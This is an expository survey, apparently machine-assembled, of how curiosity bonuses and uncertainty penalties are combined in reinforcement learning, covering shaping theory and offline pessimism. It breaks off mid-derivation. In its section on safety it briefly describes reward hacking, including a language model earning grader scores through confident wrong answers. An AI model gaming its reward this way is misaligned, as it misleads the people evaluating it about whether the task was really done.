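# Combining task reward, curiosity bonuses and uncertainty penalties in reinforcement learning: effects on exploration and safety

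## The three rewards, and what "safer" and "more exploratory" mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At each step the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, such as the angles of a robot's joints, the picture on a game screen, or the text a language model has produced so far. The agent then takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a number, called the reward. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions or probabilities of actions. Training changes the policy to increase the rewards.

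The agent maximises the discounted return, the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less: G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, points out that an agent with γ = 0 maximises only the next reward, while values close to 1 make it farsighted. A reward 100 steps away has about 37% of its full weight at γ = 0.99 and almost none at γ = 0.9.

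This scheme works poorly in two situations. If rewards are rare, an agent that acts at random may never find one to learn from. If the agent relies on learned predictions, it may head for places where the predicted outcomes are excellent only because it has little data there. Researchers have addressed the first problem with curiosity bonuses and the second with uncertainty penalties.

### The reward blend

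Put together, the pieces give the reward blend:

r = r_task + β·b − λ·u

Here r_task is the task reward, which scores what the designer wants done. The curiosity bonus b is high where states or outputs are novel, surprising or informative to the agent. The quantity u measures how uncertain the agent's predictions are, and λ·u is the uncertainty penalty. The weights β and λ, both zero or more, set how much b and u count relative to the task reward. Suppose a robot can take a familiar corridor that gives 1 unit of task reward, with b and u both zero, or an unfamiliar one that gives 0.5, with b = 2 and u = 1. At β = 0.5 and λ = 0.2, the unfamiliar corridor scores 0.5 + 1 − 0.2 = 1.3, so the robot prefers it. If λ rises to 1, the unfamiliar corridor scores only 0.5, and the robot prefers the familiar one, which still scores 1.

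Most research sets one of the weights to zero. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) adds a weighted bonus to the task reward, and the weight may shrink during training. *MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) uses only the penalty, r_task − λ·u, for offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data and cannot collect more to check a doubtful prediction. *Massive Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning for Active SLAM* (2026) uses both terms for robots that map a place while working out where they are in it. Its reward includes an exploration term, a weighted penalty for being very unsure of position, and a further reward for becoming more certain. The exploration term is strongest when uncertainty is low, so β in effect varies with uncertainty.

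Choosing the weights is hard because b and u have no natural units. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) found that the size of a prediction-error bonus can vary greatly between environments and over time, so they rescaled it by a running estimate of its spread. The penalty weight is just as hard to set. In *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021), agents trained with low fixed weights often broke the safety limit, and a high fixed weight often stopped them from learning the task at all.

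Work on language models has moved further from simply adding the rewards. *CDE* (2025) caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward, so the bonus can never turn a negative reward positive. *Towards Agents That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) trains a data-analysis agent on a weighted sum that includes scores for broad factual coverage and for low-uncertainty summaries. It compares schedules that change the weight on the low-uncertainty score over 100 training steps.

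### What the curiosity bonus can measure

The oldest bonus is based on visit counts. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, the bonus b = 1/√N(s) is large for the first visit and small for the hundredth. Counting fails on game screens because almost no image recurs exactly. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) explains how pseudo-counts solve this problem. A predictor assigns a probability to an observation, and an effective count is derived from how much that probability changes after one more sighting.

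A second family of bonuses rewards prediction error. The agent trains a model f to predict the next state s′ from the current state s and action a, and the bonus is the squared error, b = ‖f(s,a) − s′‖². If the model outputs probabilities, the corresponding bonus is surprise, −log p(s′|s,a), which is large when the model gave the next state a low probability. Both bonuses stay high wherever the world is random, which causes the noisy-TV problem.

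Random network distillation (RND) changes the thing to predict. Burda and colleagues set up two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each observation x into a list of numbers g(x). The predictor network ĝ trains on the observations that the agent has collected, and its only job is to reproduce the target's output. The bonus is its remaining error:

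b = ‖ĝ(x) − g(x)‖²

The numbers can be arbitrary because the method only needs each observation to have one fixed right answer, which the predictor gets nearly right for familiar kinds of observation and wrong for unfamiliar ones. To check this, the team trained a predictor on images of handwritten digits, mostly zeros with a varying number of examples of one other digit. The error on new images of that other digit fell as the number of training examples of it rose.

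Burda and colleagues list four causes of prediction error: too little data, randomness in what the model has to predict, a model that is too simple or lacks the necessary information, and training that fails to find the best fit. Only the first is a reason to explore. RND removes the second and third because its target is deterministic and the designer can choose one that the predictor is able to match, but training can still fail to find the best fit. *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) adds that the RND bonus is a distance with no fixed scale, not a visit count, and that how fast it fades depends on the details of network training.

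An information-gain bonus rewards the agent for learning about its environment. The agent keeps a probability distribution over possible descriptions θ of how the environment works, and the bonus is the drop in that distribution's entropy after a new observation: b = H[θ before] − H[θ after]. Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, is zero when one possibility is certain and grows as probability spreads over more of them. With neural networks, the bonus can rarely be calculated exactly. One approximation trains several predictors separately and uses the spread of their predictions, called ensemble disagreement. This spread can also serve as a penalty.

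*From Curiosity to Competence* (2025) describes empowerment as reflecting "the degree of control an agent has over its environment". The bonus is b = I(a; s′ | s), the mutual information between the action and the next state, given the current state. It measures how much knowing the action helps predict the next state. The bonus is high in a room with working switches and zero in a locked cell where every action has the same result. It does not shrink as the agent becomes familiar with the room, because the switches still give it as much control as before.

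The simplest bonus is policy entropy, b = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), where π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s. It rewards varied actions but doesn't track where the agent has been, so an agent can earn it by moving randomly around the same spot. Caron and colleagues group it with simple heuristics that work well enough in some environments but leave the agent stuck in others, especially where rewards are sparse.

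### Two kinds of uncertainty, and the penalties built on them

A newcomer to a city does not know whether the bus ride to work takes 15 minutes or 45. After a month, the newcomer knows that it averages 25, but traffic still shifts it by five minutes either way. The uncertainty that went away with experience is called epistemic, and it came from a lack of data. The remaining variation is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance and would persist however many more rides the newcomer took. In *Mind the Uncertainty*, Vlastelica, Blaes and colleagues (2023) gave an agent a bonus for epistemic uncertainty and a penalty for aleatoric uncertainty.

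Researchers commonly estimate the two kinds of uncertainty with an ensemble, a set of networks that start from different random weights and often train on different samples of the same data. Each member i predicts a next state μᵢ and a variance σᵢ², its estimate of the noise. Disagreement among the members captures epistemic uncertainty, and the learned variances capture aleatoric uncertainty, as *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) explains.

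Several penalties follow from these outputs, and Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, put them side by side:

- Predicted noise takes the largest variance that any member reports, u = maxᵢ ‖σᵢ²‖. This is the penalty in MOPO.
- Ensemble disagreement takes the largest gap between two members' predictions, u = maxᵢⱼ ‖μᵢ − μⱼ‖.
- Ensemble variance adds the average predicted noise to the spread of the predictions, and so mixes both kinds of uncertainty.

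The penalty u is hard to label as one kind of uncertainty. In the theory of Yu and colleagues, u must be an upper bound on the learned model's error, whatever its cause, and predicted noise is a practical substitute for that bound. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that researchers have interpreted such penalties as aleatoric, epistemic or both. A low u also doesn't mean that the agent is in a familiar situation. Lu and colleagues found that successful penalties track errors in the model's predictions and can be low in situations far from the recorded data.

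A lower confidence bound applies the same caution to value, the return that the agent expects from a state, rather than to the reward at each step. The agent uses the ensemble's mean estimate minus κ times the standard deviation of its estimates. With κ = 1, an option with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 counts as 6, so the agent prefers an option with a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which counts as 7.5. The weight κ has the same problem as λ. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) used such a bound in offline training on simulated walking and hopping robots. In single training runs, κ = 1 scored 77.4 on a walking task and 13.7 on a hopping task, compared with 82.5 and 58.1 for κ = 0.

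### What counts as exploring more

The most direct measure of exploration is coverage, the number of distinct states the agent reaches. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a common test because its rewards lie hundreds of steps apart, researchers count how many of the first level's 24 rooms the agent enters. Another measure is whether the agent reaches goals that are hard to find, which in a game is reflected in its score.

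An agent can explore more of a game without scoring higher. Burda and colleagues compared a curiosity bonus whose future total is counted only until "game over" with one whose total continues into the next game. Agents with the second bonus entered more rooms but scored about the same. When the task reward was removed, agents still found more than half of the rooms, but their scores were not consistently high because curiosity gave them no reason to repeat a scoring action once it had become routine.

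Neither measure shows how much the agent has learned. Viteri and colleagues describe a machine with an alarm that may or may not ever ring. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between an inspection, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and a display of random digits and colours that responds to buttons. If the task lasts at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises their count-based bonus chooses the display.

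For language models, exploration usually means producing different correct solutions across repeated attempts at a problem. A common proxy is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. The measure has to include correctness because the easiest way for a model to produce unusual answers is to give wrong ones. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this in the bonus itself. An answer that appears n times in M attempts and has estimated uncertainty u gets a bonus of (1 − n/M)·(1 − u), so a rare answer gets a large bonus only when its estimated uncertainty is low.

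### What counts as being safer

Safety studies count constraint violations, which are events the designer has forbidden, such as collisions, or in games simply deaths. The timing of the count matters a great deal. Many benchmarks test only the final policy. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, tested the final policy and also measured the average overshoot of the safety limit over the whole of training. In one task, a humanoid robot had to move forward under a speed limit. All four methods tracked this way met the safety limit at the end, so a table of final results would show them all as safe, but three had exceeded it during training, one of them by more than the full permitted amount on average.

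Total cost also doesn't distinguish ten separate one-step violations from one violation that lasts ten steps. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) therefore proposes a measure based on the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps.

Reward hacking is a different failure, in which the agent scores highly on the training reward without doing what that reward was meant to measure. For example, a language model can learn to get high scores from its grader by giving confident, wrong answers. This breaks no listed rule, so counting violations would not detect it. Avoiding reward hacking is the more relevant kind of safety for most language-model training, since a bad answer during training injures nobody.

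Success on one measure need not carry over to another. An agent that stands still, for example, has a perfect safety record but explores nothing. Conversely, an agent often has to do something unsafe to find out that it is unsafe. For this reason, every method that Tomilin and colleagues tracked in two of their navigation tasks noticeably broke the limit. Such violations are harmless in a simulator, but on a physical robot each one is a real collision. A curiosity bonus can also reward danger directly. Once the RND agents had collected the rewards they could reliably get, they often kept interacting with hazards, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience, which keeps the bonus high.

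### Weights in training and weights in decisions

The same formula can be used as a reward during training or as a rule for ranking options at decision time. In training, every update pushes the policy network towards behaviour with a high total, and this behaviour remains when the designer later removes b and u. Using the formula only as a decision rule leaves the networks unchanged.

The planner of Vlastelica and colleagues works in the second way. At each step it draws many candidate sequences of actions and uses an ensemble to predict where each would lead. It scores each candidate on predicted task cost, plus a weighted penalty for aleatoric uncertainty, minus a weighted bonus for epistemic uncertainty, plus a large penalty if the predicted chance of entering a forbidden zone exceeds a set threshold. It then carries out the first action of the sequence with the lowest score and starts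 again. The designer can change any weight between runs without retraining, although the bonus affects which data the ensemble later learns from. A planner can use a curiosity measure such as RND just as easily, as *Regularity as Intrinsic Reward for Free Play* (2023) does without a separately trained exploration policy. The equivalent for a language model is to generate several answers and keep the one with the best score after a deduction for uncertainty.

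Results from one setting are weak evidence about the other. A planner or selector picks from a limited batch of candidates, whereas training may run for millions of updates, during which the policy can learn to exploit any place where u is wrongly low. Some systems use both. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), the agent trains inside a learned simulator on task reward plus an uncertainty bonus. On the real system, a separate running total of safety costs, inflated wherever the model is uncertain, determines at every step whether the new policy may act or a cautious older one takes over.

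## Theory: how a curiosity bonus changes what the agent is trained to do

A curiosity bonus changes the total reward that training maximises, so it can also change which policy is best. The effect can be calculated exactly for idealised agents, and the simplest case takes a few lines of arithmetic.

### A goal and a screen

Suppose an agent with discount factor γ = 0.99 starts beside a screen that shows random pictures. Ten steps away is a goal that pays a task reward of 1 and ends the episode, meaning one complete run of the task. An agent that walks straight there collects the reward on its tenth step, so at the start the goal is worth 0.99⁹, or about 0.914. The screen pays a weighted bonus c = β·b for every step the agent spends watching it. Watching for ever is worth

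c + 0.99c + 0.99²c + … = c / (1 − 0.99) = 100c

The screen is therefore worth more than the goal whenever c is above about 0.009, even though a bonus of that size can be less than a hundredth of the task reward.

The agent gains nothing by watching for a while and then leaving. Each extra step of watching earns c but delays the goal by a step, which reduces the goal's value of 0.914 by 1%, again about 0.009. This comparison is the same at every step, so an agent that gains by watching once will keep watching for ever. Farsighted agents are the easiest to distract. At γ = 0.9 the bonus would have to exceed about 0.039, because each step of delay then removes a tenth of the goal's value.

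Unlike a persistent bonus, which keeps the agent from the goal for good, a fading bonus only delays it. Suppose the nth step of watching gives a bonus of 0.1/√n. The first step gives 0.1, far more than the agent loses by waiting, but after about 120 visits the bonus falls below that loss of about 0.009 and the agent leaves for the goal. Measured from the start, the delay cuts the goal's value from 0.914 to about 0.28. If the visit count carries over to later episodes, however, the agent walks straight to the goal in all of them.

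Whether a bonus counts as fading depends on when the count restarts. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, worked through a case in which it restarts with every episode. Their agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid, and its bonus was α/n, where n counted its visits to the current tile in that episode. Waiting t more steps on a tile beats moving on whenever

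1 − γᵗ < α·[1/(n+1) + γ/(n+2) + … + γᵗ⁻¹/(n+t)]

The left side is the reward lost by delaying, and the right side is the bonus gained. With γ = 0.995 and α = 0.025, waiting one step loses 0.005 and gains 0.025/(n+1), so waiting is worthwhile for the first three visits to a tile. Because the count restarts each episode, the agent has a reason to delay in every episode, however long it trains.

### Why random screens keep paying

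The screen stands for a real weakness of prediction-error bonuses, the noisy-TV problem. The expected squared error of a prediction has two parts:

expected error = (prediction − true average)² + variance of the outcome

Training reduces the first, epistemic part but not the second, aleatoric part. For example, suppose a screen shows black (0) or white (1) with equal probability. The best possible prediction is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 every time, so the average squared-error bonus never falls below 0.25. A weight of β = 0.04 turns this into c = 0.01, enough to hold the agent in the example above. A surprise bonus has the same effect, because it stays at one bit for each new picture.

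Random network distillation avoids the simplest version of this problem, because a screen that shuffles a few pictures soon becomes familiar and stops earning the agent a bonus. But Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) point out in *BAMDP Shaping* that a television with an endless supply of new pictures could still keep such an agent watching indefinitely, since each picture would be new even though none would be useful. Bonuses based on visit counts have the same weakness.

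A designer can lower β until the agent leaves the screen. The safe value depends on γ, how far away the goal is and how random the environment is, and the designer often knows none of these in advance. A low β may also be too weak to make the agent explore. A bonus that is harmless at any β would be better.

### Potential-based shaping

Reward shaping is the general term for adding rewards to guide learning, and it caused problems before curiosity bonuses became common. Forbes and colleagues recall two cases from the 1990s. A football-playing robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand beside it and vibrate. A simulated bicycle rewarded for moving towards a goal rode in small circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without reaching the goal.

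Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the extra reward and proved which form is safe. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent for changes in it:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Writing Φ₀, Φ₁, Φ₂ for the potentials of the states that the agent passes through, the discounted total is

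(γΦ₁ − Φ₀) + γ(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ²(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + … = −Φ₀

Each potential after Φ₀ appears twice with opposite signs, so the sum telescopes. If the potentials are bounded and the task never ends, only −Φ₀ remains. This term depends only on the agent's starting state, so it shifts every policy's return from that state by the same amount and leaves the best policy unchanged.

This removes the screen trap. If the place in front of the screen has a potential of 0.5 and everywhere else has 0, stepping in front of the screen gives a bonus of 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495. Each further step there gives a penalty of 0.005, and stepping away gives a penalty of 0.5. An agent that looks once and leaves receives a discounted total of 0.495 − 0.99 × 0.5 = 0. An agent that stays forever also receives 0, because its penalties of 0.005 a step have a discounted total of 0.495. Circling on the bicycle gains nothing for the same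 reason, because the penalty for riding away from the goal cancels the bonus for riding towards it.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any extra reward that isn't potential-based can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, unless it only rescales the task reward or adds a constant to it. Such a bonus can still be harmless in a particular environment. For example, a constant bonus of 0.001 at the screen is not potential-based, but the agent still goes to the goal. However, the designer can't guarantee that the bonus is harmless without knowing the environment.

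The guarantee also does not correct mistakes in the task reward. If the designer forgot to penalise collisions and the best policy under that reward collides, potential-based shaping preserves that policy. It rules out one kind of reward hacking, in which the agent pursues the bonus at the expense of the task, but it does not limit how dangerous the agent's exploration can be during training.

### Converting curiosity bonuses

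The theorem does not cover curiosity bonuses as they stand, because Φ depends only on the current state, whereas a novelty bonus depends on everything the agent has seen so far. A second problem is that if an episode stops after N steps, the sum above leaves an extra term, γᴺΦ_N, which the agent can increase by finishing in a state with a high potential. An earlier fix by Marek Grześ sets the final potential to zero.

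*Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) addresses both difficulties with a method called potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM). The agent receives its curiosity bonus as usual until the last step of the episode, when PBIM subtracts all the earlier bonuses, each scaled up to make up for discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 100-step episode leads to a subtraction of 1/0.99⁹⁹, or about 2.7, on the last. The discounted bonuses and the subtraction therefore sum to zero, whatever the agent did.

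A bonus that always adds up to zero can still help because the agent is an imperfect learner. The agent takes time to connect a penalty at the end of an episode with the novelty that earned it a bonus much earlier, and until it does, the bonus draws it into new places. A perfect optimiser would ignore the bonus from the start. The theorem guarantees that the bonus does not change the final policy, so any help with exploration comes before the agent has learned that the penalty cancels the bonus.

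PBIM requires that episodes end and that the bonus not depend on the agent's future actions. Visit counts, prediction error and RND meet the second requirement, but empowerment generally does not. Because most curiosity bonuses are positive, the correction at the last step is a large penalty, and the agent may learn that places near the end of an episode are bad, even though those are often the places it most needs to explore. To address this, a normalised version subtracts the average bonus at every step, so that the final correction is about zero on average.

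In the longer *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes and colleagues added generalized reward matching (GRM), which lets the designer choose when to subtract each bonus from the agent's reward. Each bonus must be subtracted exactly once, never before the agent has received it, and the amount subtracted must be increased to offset discounting. The designer can set a delay of D steps, with any remaining bonuses subtracted at the end of the episode. A delay of zero cancels each bonus immediately, and a delay as long as the episode gives PBIM. They proved that GRM covers every potential-based reward that meets their condition for leaving the best policies unchanged.

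In the key-and-door task, each episode lasted at most 640 steps. The results below are for γ = 0.995 and α = 0.025, the setting that tempted the agent most.

| Bonus | Average steps per episode after training | Training steps before the agent settled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 635 | never |
| Plain count bonus | 62 | 6.1 million |
| PBIM | 635 | never |
| PBIM, normalised | 51 | 1.3 million |
| GRM, delay 10, normalised | 38 | 1.2 million |
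| GRM, delay 1, normalised | 38 | 1.7 million |
| GRM, delay 1 | 36 | 5.9 million |

With the plain bonus, the agent reached the goal, which it failed to do with no bonus, but it took longer than necessary, as the waiting condition predicts. GRM removed most of this delay. Like GRM, PBIM is guaranteed in theory to leave the best policy unchanged, but that doesn't ensure that the agent learns it. One version of PBIM never learned the task, and the other still took 51 steps.

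A bonus can slow learning when the agent can already learn the task without one. The same team trained agents on a small grid with a cliff edge. An agent without a bonus found the best 13-step route after about 500 episodes, while one with a plain RND bonus needed about 4,000 episodes to reach similar rewards. The normalised PBIM and GRM agents learned about as quickly as the one with no bonus.

In long episodes, the final penalty that cancels earlier bonuses can become very large. At γ = 0.99, cancelling a bonus of 1 from the start of a 1,000-step episode requires a penalty of about 23,000. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that PBIM agents never earned any task reward in Montezuma's Revenge, because the penalties were so large that the agents could not learn anything else. GRM worked best there with a delay of one step, but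 still scored below a plain RND bonus.

Their alternative, ADOPS, keeps two running estimates, one of future task reward and one of future bonus. It changes the bonus only when the bonus would alter the agent's preference, rather than forcing it to add up to zero. If an action is worse than the current policy on task reward alone, ADOPS lowers the bonus until the action is also worse in total. If an action is at least as good on task reward, ADOPS raises the bonus where necessary so that the action is not worse in total.

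Suppose watching the screen gives a bonus of 0.05 per step and the agent's current policy is to walk to the goal. One step of watching would reduce the task value from 0.914 to 0.904, so ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under the difference of 0.009. The agent still gets a bonus for watching, but it is too small to make up for the delay. ADOPS also works when episodes never end and when the bonus depends on future actions.

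The proof for ADOPS assumes accurate value estimates, which an agent lacks early in training, when it most needs to explore. It also assumes that training does not settle on a policy that could be clearly improved by changing one action in one state. Because the early estimates are poor, a variant called ADOPES starts with the plain bonus and phases in the correction. It scored higher than plain RND over 20 runs of each (p = 0.038). A method that faded the bonus to zero by the middle of training did well at first, then lost much of its score as the bonus disappeared and never recovered. The evidence for ADOPS at this scale comes from one game.

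Another difficulty is that a curiosity bonus changes while the agent is learning from it. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of rewards that adapt during training, Bahrpeyma (2026) says it is unresolved how the speed of adaptation relates to the learner's stability. A proof about the best policy does not show whether an agent whose rewards keep changing will ever reach it.

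### What a bonus is supposed to correct

Potential-based shaping can make a bonus harmless. To work out what would make a bonus useful, Lidayan and colleagues started from an ideal explorer. This agent does not know which environment it is in, but it assigns a prior probability to each possibility and updates these probabilities as it learns. Its situation therefore consists of its physical state s and its whole history h. Planning over both is called a Bayes-adaptive problem, and the best plan explores exactly as much as is worthwhile under the prior.

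Their example is a caterpillar that has hatched on a weed. The weed provides a steady supply of food, and there is a 10% chance that a neighbouring bush is better. Going to look uses energy. If the caterpillar cares enough about the future, its best plan is to visit the bush, stay if it is better, and otherwise return to the weed for good. Many standard algorithms undervalue the trip because they evaluate each policy as though the agent would follow it forever, which leaves out the value of being able to change course after seeing the bush.

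The value of any situation splits into two parts:

V(s, h) = [V(s, h) − V(s, h₀)] + V(s, h₀)

Here h₀ is the agent's initial knowledge. The bracketed term is the value of information, the extra return the agent can expect because of what it has learned. The last term is the value of opportunity, the return an agent that had learned nothing could expect from the same physical state. A bonus or penalty helps when it corrects an error in the learning algorithm's estimate of one of these values.

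Most curiosity bonuses, including those based on prediction error, visit counts, information gain and policy entropy, correct an agent's tendency to undervalue information. A reward for getting closer to a known goal corrects a tendency to undervalue opportunity. A penalty for surprise corrects a tendency to overvalue risky states whose danger the agent has not yet learned. Lidayan and colleagues give the example of a driverless car near other vehicles that move erratically, where waiting for the car to learn the danger from accidents would be expensive.

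Each signal fails when it no longer tracks the value it stands for. In the noisy-TV problem, random pictures produce large prediction errors but give the agent no useful information. Rewarding information gain can also distract an agent in a world full of irrelevant facts. Penalties can mislead too. For example, a driverless taxi penalized for all surprise might avoid Times Square because of its changing advertisements, although the streets there are safe.

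Empowerment combines curiosity with caution. Lidayan and colleagues write it as H(a|s) − H(a|s,s′). The first term rewards keeping a variety of actions in use. The second penalises states in which the outcome no longer reveals what the agent did, such as when a predator has caught the agent. This explains why agents that sought empowerment in earlier simulations with flowing lava barricaded themselves in a corner, even though a corner offers little room to act.

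### When the harm is bounded

The Bayes-adaptive view also allows a broader version of potential-based shaping, in which Φ depends on the agent's whole history and so can represent how much the agent knows. Lidayan and colleagues proved that adding a shaping reward of this form never changes which learning algorithm is best on average over the prior, and that only rewards of this form can guarantee this in every such problem.

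This theorem applies to meta-learning, where an outer training process searches for a good learning algorithm. Lidayan and colleagues tested it on a game with two slot-machine arms, one paying out with probability 0.9 and the other with 0.1, and ten pulls per game. At first the learned algorithms switched between arms too often, so they added a reward based on how often the agent pulled the first arm that had paid out. Using this count as a potential sped up training, and the learned algorithms were still optimal. Using it as a plain bonus produced agents that stuck with the first arm that paid out, even when it was the worse one.

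For an ordinary agent learning one task, the guarantee also requires the potential to have an upper limit and never fall during training. Such a potential must eventually almost stop rising, and from then on the total bonus still to come is close to zero. So for any tolerance ε, there is a point in training after which the policy that maximises the combined reward loses less than ε of task return. The proof does not establish when that point comes, and the bonus may distract the agent by any amount before then. The proof also assumes episodes of equal length, though the designer can work around this by giving the agent the remaining bonus when an episode ends early.

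The number of different things the agent has tried meets both conditions if there are finitely many things to try. In a test with 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, using this count as the potential made an agent try more levers than it did without a bonus and then settle on the right one. An agent with an entropy bonus kept leaving the right lever to pull others, because the bonus continued to reward variety.

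The conditions are sufficient, but a bonus can violate them without doing lasting harm. For example, the sum of the 0.1/√n bonuses at the screen grows without bound, but the agent stops watching after about 120 visits.

A second test used Mountain Car, in which a car in a valley must first back up one slope to gain enough momentum to climb the other. A plain bonus for distance from the bottom of the valley taught the car to avoid the goal and keep collecting the bonus. Using that distance as an ordinary potential restored the correct optimal policy but did not help the agent learn, possibly because rolling back down cancelled the reward for climbing. A potential based on the greatest distance reached so far never falls, so the car loses nothing by rolling back. With this potential, the agent learned to reach the goal sooner than it did without shaping.

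Lidayan and colleagues object to PBIM on the same grounds. Taking back every bonus at the end of an episode gives no value to what the agent learned, even though that knowledge is still useful in the next episode. Their potentials keep their value between episodes. They also sketch a curiosity bonus that would resist noisy screens. It combines an ordinary potential for unfamiliar states, measured by a fixed model, with the best accuracy that the agent's predictor has so far reached on a fixed set of examples. Watching random pictures cannot keep raising that accuracy, so the agent soon stops earning a bonus for it.

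### An alarm that curious agents do not inspect

These results all concern whether a bonus damages the task, but a bonus can also fail to make the agent explore well. The alarm environment of Viteri and colleagues has no task reward, and the agent makes a permanent choice at the start between inspecting the machine and playing with its display. By their standard, one policy explores at least as well as another if its observations can be used to imitate, as closely as desired, what the other would have seen, whichever possible world is the true one.

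Inspection is strictly better by this standard. The display follows a known random rule, so an agent that inspected can generate the missing digits and colours by tossing coins, and it watches the same alarm as an agent that played. An agent that played cannot recover the answer it skipped, because silence at any finite time is consistent with both an alarm that rings later and one that never rings. In the worst case, it can do no better than guess the answer by tossing a coin.

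The bonuses nevertheless favour the display, each for its own reason:

- A count bonus pays for rare observations. After inspection the agent sees almost nothing but zeros, while the display keeps producing a mixture of four labels.
- Surprise pays for randomness, including randomness whose rule the agent already knows. The first observation carries two bits of surprise under either choice. After that, the display adds one bit every second step for ever. Every policy that maximises the discounted total of surprise therefore plays, for every discount factor between 0 and 1.
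- Empowerment pays for the ability to change the next digit. The working display gives one bit of influence every second step, and inspection switches it off permanently.

Lowering the weight on the bonus would not help here, because there is no task reward for it to compete with. More training would not help either, because the better an agent becomes at maximising any of these three rewards, the more reliably it skips the one informative action.

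Information gain does better. Viteri and colleagues use a prior that puts half the probability on an alarm that never rings and gives the agent two bits to learn in total. Inspecting provides one of those bits immediately, so an information-gain agent inspects under any discount factor below 1 or over any fixed number of steps. Without discounting or a time limit, it has no preference, because every policy earns the same total. Even an agent that only waits gains two bits on average in the end, since continued silence makes a future alarm ever less likely.

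Viteri and colleagues proved that, without discounting, a strictly better explorer always scores higher on total information gain if there are finitely many possible worlds and the prior gives each a probability above zero. The same holds for a related reward based on the Brier score, which uses squared probabilities. The theorem doesn't cover the alarm, which could ring after any delay, so there are infinitely many possible worlds.

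An agent rewarded for learning may still choose to learn less, depending on how learning is measured. In another of their examples, an agent can see four random bits at once, or see three of them one after another and never learn the fourth. Suppose the reward is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities. Learning all four bits at once changes the probabilities by 1.875. Learning three in turn changes them by 1 each time, or 3 in total, so the agent prefers to learn only three. If the reward is information gain instead, the options score four bits and three bits, so the agent chooses to learn all four.

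This account is in some tension with the Bayes-adaptive account of Lidayan and colleagues, in which finding out about the alarm has value only if the answer could raise the agent's return. Viteri and colleagues count any information about the world, whether or not the agent could ever use it. An information-gain bonus can therefore pass the alarm test and still waste an agent's time on facts irrelevant to its task. The Bayes-adaptive standard seems more useful for an agent with one known task, while the alarm test suits an agent that explores before anyone has decided what it will be used for.

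Viteri and colleagues caution that their results describe policies that maximise each reward perfectly, which agents in training do not do. An agent with a count bonus might inspect the machine several times while it is still acting at random, so its training data would contain the answer even if its final policy never inspects the machine. Training can also miss the best policy, as when the PBIM agents failed to find one that was provably still optimal.

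## Theory: what an uncertainty penalty guarantees, and how it combines with curiosity

An agent that learns from recorded data can only estimate the value of each action, and the action with the highest estimate tends to be one whose value is overestimated. Suppose a log covers 101 actions, each with a random reward whose standard deviation is 1. One action has a true average of 0.5 and appears 400 times. The other 100 have a true average of 0 and appear once each. The estimate for the good action will be close to 0.5, but the highest estimate among the other 100 will be about 2.5 on average. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will therefore almost certainly choose one whose true average is 0.

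*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) calls this problem spurious correlation. Each estimate is right on average, but the agent uses the same data to make the estimates and to choose between them, so it favors actions whose estimates are high by luck. An uncertainty penalty corrects this. If the agent deducts four standard errors from every estimate, the luckiest action tried only once scores about 2.5 − 4 = −1.5 and the good action scores about 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the agent chooses the good action.

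### The basic guarantee

Let Q(a) be the true value of an action a and Q̂(a) the agent's estimate of it. The guarantee needs one condition, that the penalty is at least as large as the error for every action:

|Q̂(a) − Q(a)| ≤ λu(a)

The penalised value L(a) = Q̂(a) − λu(a) then never overstates the true value. Let â be the action with the highest penalised value, which the agent takes, and a* the action that is really best. Then

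Q(â) ≥ L(â) ≥ L(a*) ≥ Q(a*) − 2λu(a*)

The first inequality holds because a penalised value never exceeds the true value, and the second because the agent chose the action with the highest penalised value. The third holds because the estimate for a* may be too low by as much as λu(a*), and the penalty subtracts the same amount again. The agent therefore loses at most twice the penalty on the best action, which is 0.4 in the example. There is less than a 1% chance that any of the 101 estimates is wrong by more than four standard errors, so the guarantee holds with a probability above 99%.

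Jin and colleagues proved the same for tasks with many steps. At each step, λu must bound the error in the agent's estimate of the next reward plus the value of the state that follows. Over H steps, the loss is at most

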